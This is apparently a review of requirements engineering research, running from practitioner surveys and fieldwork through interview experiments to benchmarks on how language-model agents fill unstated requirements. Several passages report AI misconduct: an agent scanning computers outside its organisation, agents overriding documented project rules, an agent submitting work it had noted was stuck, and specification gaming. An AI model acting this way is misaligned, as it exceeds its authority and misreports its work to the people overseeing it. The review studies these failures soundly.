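*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries who build systems with machine-learning components. Respondents described up to three problems in their own words, so no ready-made list could suggest the answers. They most often described trouble understanding the problem and the business, and unclear goals and requirements. Alves and colleagues conclude that the problems are comparable to those in conventional software, though several of the researchers had also worked on the NaPiRE surveys of requirements problems and would have recognised the pattern easily.

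The working practices differ more. Of the respondents, 55% said that data scientists handled requirements in their organisations, and only 11% said that requirements engineers did. About 17% said that their projects did not document requirements. Selecting metrics was among the most difficult activities for 34%, and a metric that a system learns to maximise is a proxy for what its developers want.

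Some more recent surveys do not ask about omissions, such as *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (2026), which covers where practitioners use generative AI in requirements work and what hinders them. The closest evidence on AI agents comes from *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 36 practitioners who develop them. Their teams typically start from a vague need, build a first version, watch what it does and then revise what they ask for. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message, often replaces a separate requirements document. Much remains unstated, and one interviewee said that the demand for the model to work well is "always both stated and unstated".

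Teams then learn from failures what they left out. One team told an agent to act as an analyst and examine logs. The agent took the role too literally and began writing scripts to scan computers outside the organisation, so the interviewee proposed a drastic rewrite of its prompt. The rule against scanning outside computers was presumably an implicit requirement, since anyone on the team would have agreed to it at once. Another team found, when reviewing failures, that its agent was overconfident. The team added a requirement against this, and the product manager delayed the release. Some projects were exceptions, including a small one whose first written requirements turned out to be nearly right.

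Cannavale and colleagues relied only on practitioners' accounts and did not examine prompts or test suites, so they cannot say how many requirements each team discovered this way or how many it never discovered. The method also depends on someone recognising a failure. That is easy when a script scans other people's computers, but a closed ticket looks the same whether or not the agent has solved the problem.

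### Following ship surveyors

Sporsem and colleagues did their study at DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships. DNV was replacing the software, first released in 2004, that its about 1,000 surveyors used to plan inspections and report defects. The developers had made a serious effort to elicit the surveyors' requirements. They held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, and every two or three months some of these surveyors tried new features while the developers watched over a video call.

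The researchers interviewed three surveyors and six developers and managers. They also spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors, which meant crawling through storage tanks, climbing crane towers and driving for hours to remote ports.

Observers on board saw why surveyors avoided part of the software. Surveyors were supposed to enter each defect in the application during the inspection, but they could write only in unplanned breaks, for example while the crew measured the gas in a tank before letting anyone in. The breaks were short, and the application needed many taps and used names that surveyors did not always recognise, so they took photographs or made handwritten notes instead. In interviews, surveyors had simplified their descriptions of the work and left such details out. Sporsem and colleagues class this as an unknown unknown, but the surveyors clearly knew that their breaks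 were short. They had not noticed that this mattered to the software, which makes the requirement tacit rather than emergent.

DNV added a chat function to the software to save the advice that surveyors give each other, so that colleagues with similar problems could use it later. Surveyors used the chat for simple questions but telephoned about difficult ones, because a colleague on the phone could ask questions back. The chat therefore missed the conversations that DNV most wanted to save.

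Ship surveys also tend to begin over coffee with the captain, when the surveyor and captain plan the day using drawings and checklists, sometimes on the surveyor's screen. A captain who gets on with the surveyor will have hatches opened and tanks cleared. Surveyors thought this informal side of the job was irrelevant to the developers, so the developers did not know that captains would also be looking at their software.

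A simpler loss was the red marking for new items in DNV's old checklists. A later system dropped it, so surveyors had to search through menus to find out what had changed. They would surely have objected if anyone had asked them about removing it.

Observing surveyors at work did not let the researchers put everything the surveyors knew into words. Within a few minutes of boarding, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive environments, and he went on to find numerous other defects. Experienced surveyors notice fresh paint, an untidy deck or a tense crew, and use such clues to decide where to look. The researchers could list the clues but could not state the rule that led from them to the lights. They recommend software that leaves room for this judgement instead of prescribing a fixed workflow. This is reasonable advice for a tool that experts will use, but it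 is of little help to someone writing a reward function for a system that will replace them.

### What observation costs and what it can show

Sending developers to a ship means paying for travel and protective equipment and losing their working time. DNV's developers had repeatedly asked to go. Sporsem and colleagues argue that even a week in the field may well be worth the cost, and that what they learned in a few days could have saved many hours of development, though they did not measure the saving. Sommerville, in *Requirements and Design*, acknowledges the limits of fieldwork for complex systems but recommends short observational studies as a normal part of requirements work. In Alves and colleagues' survey of practitioners on AI projects, 37% reported using observation and 56% reported using interviews.

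The DNV study shows that important requirements can go unnoticed through a workshop and repeated user tests, because people simplify when they describe their work or leave out details they think developers don't need. But the study cannot show how many requirements the developers had missed, or how often this happens elsewhere. Surveyors work on a different ship every day, so their work may be unusually hard to understand from an office. The study also isn't a clean test of observation against interviews, since the researchers spent far longer with surveyors on ships than interviewing them.

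Much of the earlier observational work took place in air traffic control, where people stay in one room. Sommerville, Rodden and colleagues, in *Integrating ethnography into the requirements engineering process*, describe a project from the early 1990s in which sociologists studied controllers at work while software engineers used their findings to build a prototype display for flight information. According to Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, this research marked the start of a social turn in requirements gathering. It drew attention to how controllers used paper flight strips, their main tool besides radar. The strips took a long time to replace with digital versions, which *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024) cites as a reason to find out why people work as they do before changing anything.

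Procter and Rouncefield returned to British air traffic control to look for requirements for AI agents. They observed two operations rooms and talked to 12 controllers. Current software warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close, and controllers learn from experience which warnings to ignore. One said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were not real conflicts. Another, perhaps speaking of a different tool, called 90% of its output "spot on" and knew where to be careful with the rest. Controllers could describe this knowledge when asked, so observation was not the only way to discover it. The two methods also check each other. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), from the same line of research, describes using interviews to test whether the observers had understood what they saw.

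Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool need not be perfectly reliable to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise the situations in which it is likely to be wrong. An accuracy score does not measure whether a tool meets this requirement. A new version could make fewer errors yet be harder to work with because its remaining errors no longer follow a pattern that controllers know.

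## How much of a client's knowledge interviews record

Alejandrina Aranda, Oscar Dieste and Natalia Juristo, of the Technical University of Madrid, measured how much of a client's knowledge an interview captures. They listed everything the client would know, then trained someone to play the client.

### Interviews with a known answer

*Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste et al., 2024) reports 12 quasi-experiments of this kind. They are quasi-experiments because researchers cannot randomly assign years of experience. The analysts usually had 30 minutes to question the client however they liked, though in two of the studies several analysts questioned the client together for up to an hour. After the interview, the analysts had up to 90 minutes to write down everything they had learned, in any format. A researcher then compared each report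 with the list and scored the analyst by the share of listed elements the report included.

The analysts worked on either control software for a battery-recycling plant, which hardly anyone knew about beforehand, or a text-messaging application, which was familiar to everyone. The lists had 51 and 54 elements of three kinds: concepts (such as "supplier"), processes ("crush the button cells") and requirements ("shut down the shredder when its output bin holds a set quantity of powder").

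The study's 124 subjects were mostly master's students in software engineering, and included 21 people attending a requirements conference. Fourteen of the students worked on both systems and were counted twice, so the study involved 110 people.

Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024), in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*, went through the same reports element by element. On average, a report contained 42% of the elements for the recycling plant and 35% of those for the messaging application. Their counts for the individual elements also give the average share for each kind:

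| Kind of element | Recycling plant | Messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 47% | 60% |
| Processes | 44% | 32% |
| Requirements | 30% | 26% |

Analysts recorded requirements least often. Of the 88 reports on the recycling plant, 85 mentioned batteries, but only one mentioned that the software must shut down the distiller when the distillation time is up. All 36 reports on the messaging application mentioned messages, but only one mentioned that a sound should accompany the pop-up for a new message. Aranda and her colleagues did not find this surprising, since analysts tend to use a first conversation to understand the client's field and leave the system's details for later.

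The analysts had enough time, and most finished early. Longer interviews were not associated with higher scores, and a second session did not raise them. Analysts apparently stopped because they were satisfied with what they had understood, although most said afterwards that they would hold more interviews if they could.

### Why several interviewers miss the same things

An average score does not show whether analysts miss the same elements or different ones. If two analysts each record 40% of the elements, together they may have anything from 40% to 80%. Aranda and colleagues therefore measure each element's *visibility*, the probability that an analyst identifies it, which they estimate as the share of analysts whose reports include it. An element counts as visible if clearly more than half of the analysts reported it, non-visible if clearly fewer than half did, and undetermined otherwise.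 The researchers describe 50% as identification "by chance", but an analyst who guessed would not be right half the time, so 50% is just a convenient dividing line.

| Concepts and processes | Visible | Undetermined | Non-visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling plant | 47% | 8% | 44% |
| Messaging | 23% | 31% | 46% |

The table leaves out requirements, which were visible less often. None of the 15 requirements for the recycling plant was visible. For the messaging application, three of the 28 were visible: users log in with an ID and password, they can send a message, and messages contain only plain text.

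Adding interviewers helps less than expected because the same elements tend to be missing from every report. For the recycling plant, if all 51 elements were equally easy to find, two random reports would together contain about 66% of them, and five would contain 93%. The actual figures are 58% and about 78%. Such shared omissions also cause problems for methods that use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate what both have missed.

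The visible elements cluster around whatever is most central to the system. For the recycling plant, the central elements were the batteries, the machines and the step that separates one kind of battery from another. The researchers hypothesize that analysts start there and move on to whatever is directly connected, so they seldom reach the waste vats or the collection notes at the far end of the process. This fits the pattern, but the researchers did not test it by tracking the order of questions in the interviews.

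### Lost between the conversation and the report

An element may be missing from a report because the analyst never asked about it, the client never mentioned it, or the analyst heard it but did not write it down. To separate these causes, the visibility study added two quasi-experiments with no interview. (They bring its totals to 14 quasi-experiments, 134 subjects and what the paper calls 148 interviews.) The 24 additional students listened to a recording of just under seven minutes that described the whole system. They had 20 minutes and could stop the recording and rewind it. They wrote a report and then answered a questionnaire about the system.

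| Average share of elements identified | Recycling plant | Messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, then report | 42% | 35% |
| Recording, then report | 56% | 35% |
| Recording, then questionnaire | 67% | 71% |

Hearing everything improved the reports on the recycling plant by 14 points but did not improve those on the messaging application. The questionnaire brought out much more and doubled the messaging group's score. Aranda and colleagues conclude that more of the omissions arise in writing the report than in the conversation, because analysts leave out much of what they have learned.

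The effect may be smaller than the table suggests. A questionnaire that asks about an element can remind someone of it, or let them work out an answer they would never have produced unprompted. The messaging group had only ten students, and they wrote very little, which the researchers acknowledge lowered their report scores. For the recycling plant, the gap between report and questionnaire was 11 points, slightly less than the gain from replacing the interview with the recording, so the conversation seems to have mattered about as much as the writing in that case.

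Even so, the result adds a source of specification gaps that does not depend on what the client can express. The manager of the support desk might tell an analyst that a ticket should close only when the problem is solved. The analyst might understand this, think it too obvious to write down, and hand the programmer a document without it. The requirement was neither tacit nor implicit when the manager stated it, but the programmer still would not learn of it from the document. A simple remedy would be to question analysts about what they heard before anyone relies on their report.

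### Experience, familiarity and the client

Experienced analysts did no better than inexperienced ones for the recycling plant. Aranda and colleagues looked at years spent interviewing, working on requirements, developing software and working in industry generally, which together explained only 2% of the variation in scores. Analysts with no more than a year of interviewing experience averaged 44%, and those with at least five years averaged 43%.

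For the messaging application, scores were about 4.4 points higher for each year of interviewing experience and about 2.6 points lower for each year in industry. Neither result quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The figures are weak evidence because only 29 analysts provided enough information for the calculation, and only one person in the messaging group had interviewed for five years or more.

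The researchers also suggest that experience prevents very poor interviews, because the lowest score rises with years of requirements work. However, they drew the line showing this rise by hand, and far fewer of the analysts had long experience. A small group is less likely to include an unusually bad result, whatever its members' skill.

Knowing the client's field seems to help interviewers a little. In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo had the same students interview clients about one familiar and one unfamiliar system, and repeated the experiment with two more systems. Neither experiment detected an effect of familiarity, but the two combined showed a small one. In the visibility study, by contrast, more elements were visible for the unfamiliar recycling plant than for the messaging application. The researchers tentatively attribute this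 to the messaging application being more complicated.

The client made a much bigger difference. In the domain-knowledge study, Aranda and colleagues report an estimated gap of 26 percentage points between two clients, although both had prepared from the same list and neither was supposed to hold anything back. In the visibility study, all 12 analysts who interviewed one client about the recycling plant reported that it had suppliers, but only 40% of the 68 who interviewed another client did. Language may explain part of this, since the first client spoke his native Spanish and the second spoke English as a foreign language. The comparison still suggests that a project can lose a good deal of information because of who happens to answer the questions.

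### Questions that find more

Better questions appear to help more than longer experience. Pitts and Browne asked 54 practising analysts to find the requirements for an online grocery shop. Each analyst held an unstructured interview, then a second one using a set of prompts. The prompts were either general questions or *procedural* prompts, which are more specific questions designed to overcome the mental obstacles that make analysts overlook things or stop too soon. As Aranda and colleagues summarise the results, analysts who used procedural prompts found more requirements, covered more categories and went deeper into each one.

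Browne and Rogich used the same grocery shop with 45 people and compared three sets of questions. The most abstract set, with questions such as "Who uses the system?", produced the fewest requirements. More concrete questions, such as what their customers would want the system to do, produced more. The three sets did not differ significantly in how many categories of requirement they covered.

A structured interview can make up for a lack of experience. Agarwal and Tanniru gave some novices an interview script based on a general model of business decisions, and these novices elicited more of the rules behind a budgeting decision than experienced analysts without one. This makes sense if analysts otherwise stay close to the central topics, because a script has them ask about subjects that would not have come up in conversation. Clients need prompting too. In a later survey by Burnay and colleagues,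 who also studied clients' default assumptions, users said they would bring up some topics unprompted but not others.

A script can only cover subjects that its author thought of. For the rest, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi recommend paying attention to ambiguity. In the practice interviews they studied, an unclear remark was often the first sign that the client knew something he had not managed to say, though analysts usually treat such remarks as obstacles. Suppose the experienced employee at the support desk says that she closes a ticket "when it feels settled". By asking what she means, the analyst may learn that she distinguishes satisfied customers from those who have given up.

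The evidence for this consists of examples, so it does not show how often an ambiguity leads to tacit knowledge or how many tacit requirements cause no ambiguity. Ambiguity also fails as a cue when an incomplete statement sounds clear. "Keep the number of open tickets as low as possible" is not ambiguous, so an analyst listening for unclear remarks would not have questioned it.

Someone who knows nothing about a client's field may ask about things that seem too obvious to mention. Hadar and colleagues found that students who knew a field asked more specific questions, but that some who knew it well did worse than they could have, because they were overconfident or short of time and skipped questions whose answers seemed obvious. Niknafs and Berry added people ignorant of the field to brainstorming teams. In their first experiment, with 19 teams of three, these teams produced more ideas for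 requirements. When they enlarged the experiment to 40 teams, those with at least one ignorant member still produced more, but Aranda and colleagues report that the mix of knowledge had no significant effect on the number of ideas of any kind. Brainstorming is also meant to produce new ideas, whereas an interview has to find out what a particular client already knows. These experiments do not establish that an ignorant colleague is useful in an interview, though one may well be.

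Training helps with some mistakes more than others. Bano and colleagues used the common mistakes of student interviewers as teaching material. Ferrari and others later had 43 students conduct a practice interview, look for mistakes in their own and each other's work, and then interview again. According to Aranda and colleagues, the students improved most at definite tasks, such as summarising at the end or asking a follow-up question. Mistakes in behaviour were harder to correct, and students still left out some questions they should have asked. A missing question is the mistake most likely to leave a requirement undiscovered, and the interviewer cannot notice it at the time.

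### From one interview to a whole project

A score of 42% does not mean that software projects miss 58% of their requirements, because real analysts also go back to the client, read documents and show people prototypes, and the client can read the report and object to it. A requirement that is missing after half an hour may turn up in the third week, and nobody followed these reports long enough to find out which omissions would have remained. The finding that a second session added nothing comes from small, simplified systems that the analysts already thought they understood, so it is weak evidence about projects in which each meeting raises new problems.

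In other ways the experiments were easier than real work. The researchers could list only what their client knew and could say, so the lists contain no requirement like the surveyors' feeling for which part of a ship to inspect. They contain no emergent requirements either, because nobody built or used the systems. The clients answered willingly, and there was only one at a time, so no departments had conflicting requirements. The researchers also left out business rules and requirements such as speed and security.

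The scoring gives every element equal weight, so an analyst who forgot that the plant extracts nickel lost as much as one who forgot that the distiller must stop when its time is up. Someone building the control software could probably find out about the nickel easily, whereas leaving out the timer could ruin a batch or damage the machine. The experiments are therefore much more useful for showing which kinds of information analysts tend to miss than for predicting how often those omissions cause a project to go wrong.

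### Language models as interviewers

A language model that writes software could also interview the client. In *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models much as the Madrid researchers tested people. They rewrote 101 detailed website descriptions from an existing benchmark as full lists of requirements. For each website, they then wrote a short initial request that kept the main functions but left out details a client would normally have to clarify. The requests left out 632 requirements in total, about six per website, concerning how users interact with the site, what content it shows and how it looks.

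Another language model played the client. It had the missing requirements but revealed one only when a question touched on it. The interviewer could ask one question per turn for up to 20 turns and could stop early. The table gives the results when the models asked questions without first reasoning step by step.

| Model | Average turns | All missing requirements found | Interaction | Content | Style |
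|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

Most of the models stopped after a few questions. GPT-5.2 nearly always used all 20 turns but still found only 13% of the missing requirements. When the models reasoned before each question, they asked useful questions earlier but did not reliably find more requirements. The share DeepSeek found fell from 32% to 19%, while GLM-4.7's rose from 15% to 20%. The average share also varied by type of website, from 5% for online shops to 27% for dashboards.

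Hardly any model asked about appearance. This looks like the clusters in the Madrid reports, where analysts covered the central subjects and never got to the rest. The omission may be easy to fix, since one line in the instructions could tell the model to ask about style. Jin and colleagues suggest giving interviewers an explicit map of the subjects to cover, similar to the scripts that helped human novices, but they have not tested it.

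They also found that questions exploring a new subject succeeded more often than questions clarifying something the client had already said (47% against 5% for DeepSeek). This is poor evidence against using ambiguity as a cue. The simulated client worked from a tidy list and had no half-formed knowledge that could make its answers ambiguous. The researchers also instructed the model that judged the interviews to check for a link to a missing requirement only when a question explored something new, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage.

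To check the simulated client, Jin and colleagues gave it the questions from 33 interviews with human clients. Its responses matched the humans' fairly well on when to reveal a requirement, though it withheld one in 13% of the cases where they had revealed it. It is also designed never to volunteer information, whereas a real client who wants a website will often start talking about colours without being asked. Some of the details that the researchers removed, such as a particular visual style, could not be inferred from context, so an interviewer could find them only by asking.

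OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this test, so the scores may understate what current systems can do. The scores also can't be compared with the 42% and 35% from Madrid, because those figures include the central elements that almost everyone finds, which Jin and colleagues had already put in the initial request. The Madrid scores for requirements alone, 30% and 26%, are more comparable, but those analysts also had to write everything down afterwards. No human interviewed the simulated client about the 101 websites, and a person might not do very well either if limited to one question at a time with a client who never volunteers anything.

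## How programmers and language models fill gaps they are not told about

A program written from an incomplete requirement still has to do something in the cases the requirement leaves out. If nobody has said whether a list should be in ascending or descending order, the code will print it in one order or the other. A programmer or a language model can ask which order is wanted, choose one and note the choice, or choose one without mentioning it.

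### Eight gaps in one sentence

*Incomplete Software Requirements and Assumptions Made by Software Engineers* (Albayrak, Kurtoğlu and Bıçakçı, 2009) reported an experiment with 251 engineers from eight companies in Turkey. Each engineer received a single requirement on paper: when a user enters a positive number, the program should list the even numbers below it. The engineers took about 15 minutes to answer with source code, pseudocode or screen sketches. The sheet included an instruction, in capital letters, to list any questions or assumptions.

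The requirement leaves at least eight things open. For example, it doesn't exclude negative numbers, so a literal reading produces an endless list of even numbers below the input. The table shows how many questions or assumptions engineers wrote down, on average, about each gap.

| Gap | What the requirement doesn't settle | Average per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping condition | Where the list ends | 0.442 |
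| Input type | Whether the input must be a whole number | 0.335 |
| Validation | How the program checks the input | 0.163 |
| Order | Whether the list runs up or down | 0.076 |
| Format | What the list looks like | 0.052 |
| Application type | Console, desktop or web | 0.044 |
| Error messages | Which errors to show, and how to handle them | 0.036 |
| Prompt | What text asks the user for a number | 0.004 |

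The averages add up to 1.15 out of a possible 8, so the engineers raised about 14% of the gaps and filled the rest silently. The paper's total of 1.50 also includes assumptions about other matters. An average of 0.004 means one engineer in the sample mentioned the prompt.

In interviews afterwards, the engineers said they avoided silent assumptions about anything that could change the algorithm, but made them freely about things that would be easy to fix later, such as the wording of a message. This policy is sensible if they can tell which gaps will be easy to fix. The researchers then showed them a use they had in mind for the program, a game in which children type the number as text and the list appears in different shapes. Almost all the engineers now agreed that the input type and the format might be hard to change. They had judged how hard the gaps would be to fix without knowing how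 the program would be used.

More than 90% of the engineers filled the gap about order silently, and most of those interviewed said they hadn't realised there was anything to decide, so not every silent choice was a decision to save time. The gaps engineers noticed depended partly on their current work. Those who built safety-critical systems raised the input type most often, and those moving a console program to the web raised the format most often. Experience made little difference, with each extra year adding about 0.07 written assumptions.

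In *Are Software Engineers’ Responses to Incomplete Requirements Related to Project Characteristics?*, Albayrak, Albayrak and Kılıç (2009) gave the same requirement to 92 engineers on 16 projects and reported that the engineers made about 22% of the gaps explicit. Engineers on projects for military clients averaged 2.4 written assumptions, compared with 1.3 on projects for international clients, but there were only seven projects of each kind. The two studies probably share some participants, so they do not independently confirm each other.

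The figure for real projects may differ a good deal from the 14%. The researchers forbade questions during the exercise, whereas an engineer at work can ask a colleague. The program was trivial and nobody was going to use it, so participants had little reason to worry about details. The experiment also counted only what people wrote down and did not check whether their guesses were right. An engineer who chose ascending order without saying so probably chose what most users would want.

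### What models supply by default

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked how well language models guess requirements that prompts leave out. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, a language model's suggestions and errors in models' answers, keeping only those that at least one of three human annotators thought important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement was stated equally often. Scripts and another language model then checked the answers against all 20.

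GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary. It was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have already learned common format conventions in training, while conditional requirements often concern unusual cases that are hard to predict.

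These guesses also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as the models' responses to stated requirements did. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. New versions tend to follow instructions better, which helps them keep meeting stated requirements, but their default behaviour can change in any direction. If a developer leaves a requirement out of the prompt because the model already meets it, a later version may stop meeting it.

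Putting every requirement in the prompt caused a different problem. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated, but with 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim can break other formatting rules. The models also met some requirements less often without any obvious conflict, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

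The researchers then used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state. For Llama 3.3, this raised average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points over prompts that stated 19 requirements, and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. Leaving out requirements the model meets anyway seems to help it meet the others.

### Newer models and harder gaps

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models, and related tests give mixed evidence on whether stating more still does harm. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a model had to decide how to respond to a user's preferences, such as by acting on them or asking a question, and then supply suitable content. The share of GPT-6 Astra's responses that met every check rose from 51% to 94% when the prompt stated what the response had to contain.

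By contrast, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 47 programming problems on which models consistently did better with a less precise description. In some of them, a stated limit on the input led the model to write a faulty optimisation, and when the limit was left out, it wrote a simpler program that worked. A stated requirement can therefore mislead a model even when the prompt doesn't contain a long list of requirements.

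Liu and colleagues, who gave the example of a checkout retry that charges customers twice, tested how agents handle missing requirements that are specific to a project. They built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's code, records or behaviour. The user's first instruction covered at most two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none.

The eight strongest models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks when the instruction stated every requirement, but only between 3% and 28% on their first attempt when it left some out. A model failed a task if it missed even one requirement, so this measure is harsher than Yang's. The models still met 42% to 69% of the individual requirements under the partial instruction.

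In the 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the agents often had the evidence they needed. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one of its own. In 21, the agent's own trial run printed the violation, but the agent never corrected it. Agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when prompted to treat it as complete.

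Sirdeshmukh and Wetter collected everyday requests such as "delete old documents" and found that the best of 16 models met all the unstated expectations in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and Liu and colleagues put a gap in every task, so neither result shows how often models guess wrongly in ordinary use.

### Choices that leave no trace

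A wrong guess does less damage if someone can see that it was a guess. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gives the example of a function that calculates the volume of a sphere from its radius. The request doesn't specify what should happen if the radius is negative, but the finished program will do something, and nothing in the code marks that behavior as a choice.

Mitsui built 40 tasks, each with one choice that the requirements left open and two reference programs that differed only in that choice. Three models then wrote 600 test suites from the same requirements. In 42.7% of the suites, no test could distinguish the two programs, so the suite would pass with either choice.

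Reviewing programs after they were written did not help much either. When Mitsui asked a model where a finished program might depart from the user's intention, the model named the open choice in only 4 of 30 reviews. When the model reviewed the requirement instead, it named the choice every time, but it typically listed seven points per review, most of them about something else. A person would still have to work out which ones mattered.

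Another idea is to run a model several times and look for disagreement. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on short Python exercises with details removed. Depending on the model and the version of the exercises, all ten programs a model wrote for a task behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. Comparing runs cannot reveal a guess that the model makes every time. The request may not reveal the gap either, because a request that leaves out a fact can be perfectly clear. An ambiguous request at least contains its competing readings, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out.

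People also leave information out of requests that don't involve programming. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write reports with citations. They first looked at conversations in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked, most often about scope, such as the period or population of interest. The sample included only conversations with reworded questions, so it doesn't show how often first questions are incomplete in general.

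Wen and colleagues then removed similar details from questions in existing benchmarks. The agents seldom asked for the missing details and relied more on what they had learned in training. Their reports covered less of what the original questions required, but where the researchers could check, the citations supported the claims about as well as before. Checking only the citations would therefore not have revealed the drop in coverage.

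### Whether agents ask, and what asking gains

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents ask about missing details. They took 500 issues from open-source projects, each describing a fault or a wanted change, and used a language model to shorten them, removing important details. Another model, given the full text, played the user. Agents almost never asked anything unless the prompt encouraged them to.

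Encouraging agents to ask questions affected models differently. When told only that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened issues. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked none about 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either prompt. Llama 3.1, by contrast, asked about 93% of the issues that were already complete. When the researchers required questions, agents resolved up to 74% more of the shortened issues than they did without asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 came within 11% of its performance on the full descriptions.

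An agent may also discover a gap only after starting work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that an agent could hardly resolve by guessing. A database task might ask about "quick" pit stops without saying how short a quick stop is. Given three attempts, the models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could access the database but only 11% when it could not, because many gaps become visible only in the data.

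The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent has confirmed, so they do nothing to encourage questions. To see whether training could, they gave a smaller model 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward for the share of gaps found. Leaving the final reward aside, a question is worth asking under these rules if it has more than a one in four chance of addressing a gap:

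$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p) > 0 \quad\text{when}\quad p > 0.25$$

The trained model asked better questions and completed more unseen tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa. The count of useful questions is itself a proxy, but the penalty removes the most obvious way to game it, which is to ask about everything.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test of how much agents gain by asking questions. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client for as long as it chose, and then built the software without further contact. The researchers also tested two models both without any questions and with all the requirements stated in advance. A task counted as complete only if the software passed every test.

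| Model | No questions | Questions first | All requirements stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore made up for more than half of the drop in performance caused by the incomplete request. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking. Some of the remaining failures had causes other than missing information, since the two models in the table failed at least a quarter of the tasks even with everything stated. Depending on the model, the agents also gave wrong answers on about 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

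These agents did much better than the language models that Jin and colleagues tested as interviewers, perhaps because Li and colleagues told them to ask about critical details, such as the software's inputs and outputs. In both studies the simulated client knew every requirement and could state it, so the gains apply mainly to implicit requirements. Asking the user would not have been enough in Liu's tasks, where the user did not know the missing requirements either.

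Asking a clarifying question can even make things worse. Mitsui cites a result by Richter and Papadakis in which one round of clarification increased the share of exercises on which a model settled on a single wrong reading, to between 37% and 77%. They attribute this to the questions being drawn from differences between the model's own attempts. If all the attempts share a mistaken assumption, none of the questions will be about it.

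### Guessing and gaming

An engineer who lists the even numbers in descending order for a user who wanted them ascending has made a *wrong guess*. If the engineer never mentioned the order, it was also a *silent guess*, although a silent guess can be right. Neither kind of guess is necessarily specification gaming, which also requires a high score. But if the tests don't check the order, the descending list passes them and does something nobody intended, so it meets the definition of specification gaming by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, even though the engineer had nothing to gain from it.

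That definition is useful for counting outcomes, but predicting them requires knowing whether the score influenced the choice. In principle, an experimenter could find out by changing what earns a high score while keeping the system's information about the user's wishes the same. Suppose the support agent closes a ticket whenever a customer writes "fine, thanks". If it has misunderstood the phrase, it should keep closing those tickets even after training that doesn't reward it for doing so. If it stops, it was probably closing them because of the reward.

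Wrong guesses and gaming also respond differently to information. Telling a system about a missing requirement works well against a wrong guess, as the rise from 6% to 75% in Li's experiment shows. It may not stop gaming if the score still leaves out the requirement, as in the customer-service test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where the prompt already stated the rule about rating links but the score didn't account for it.

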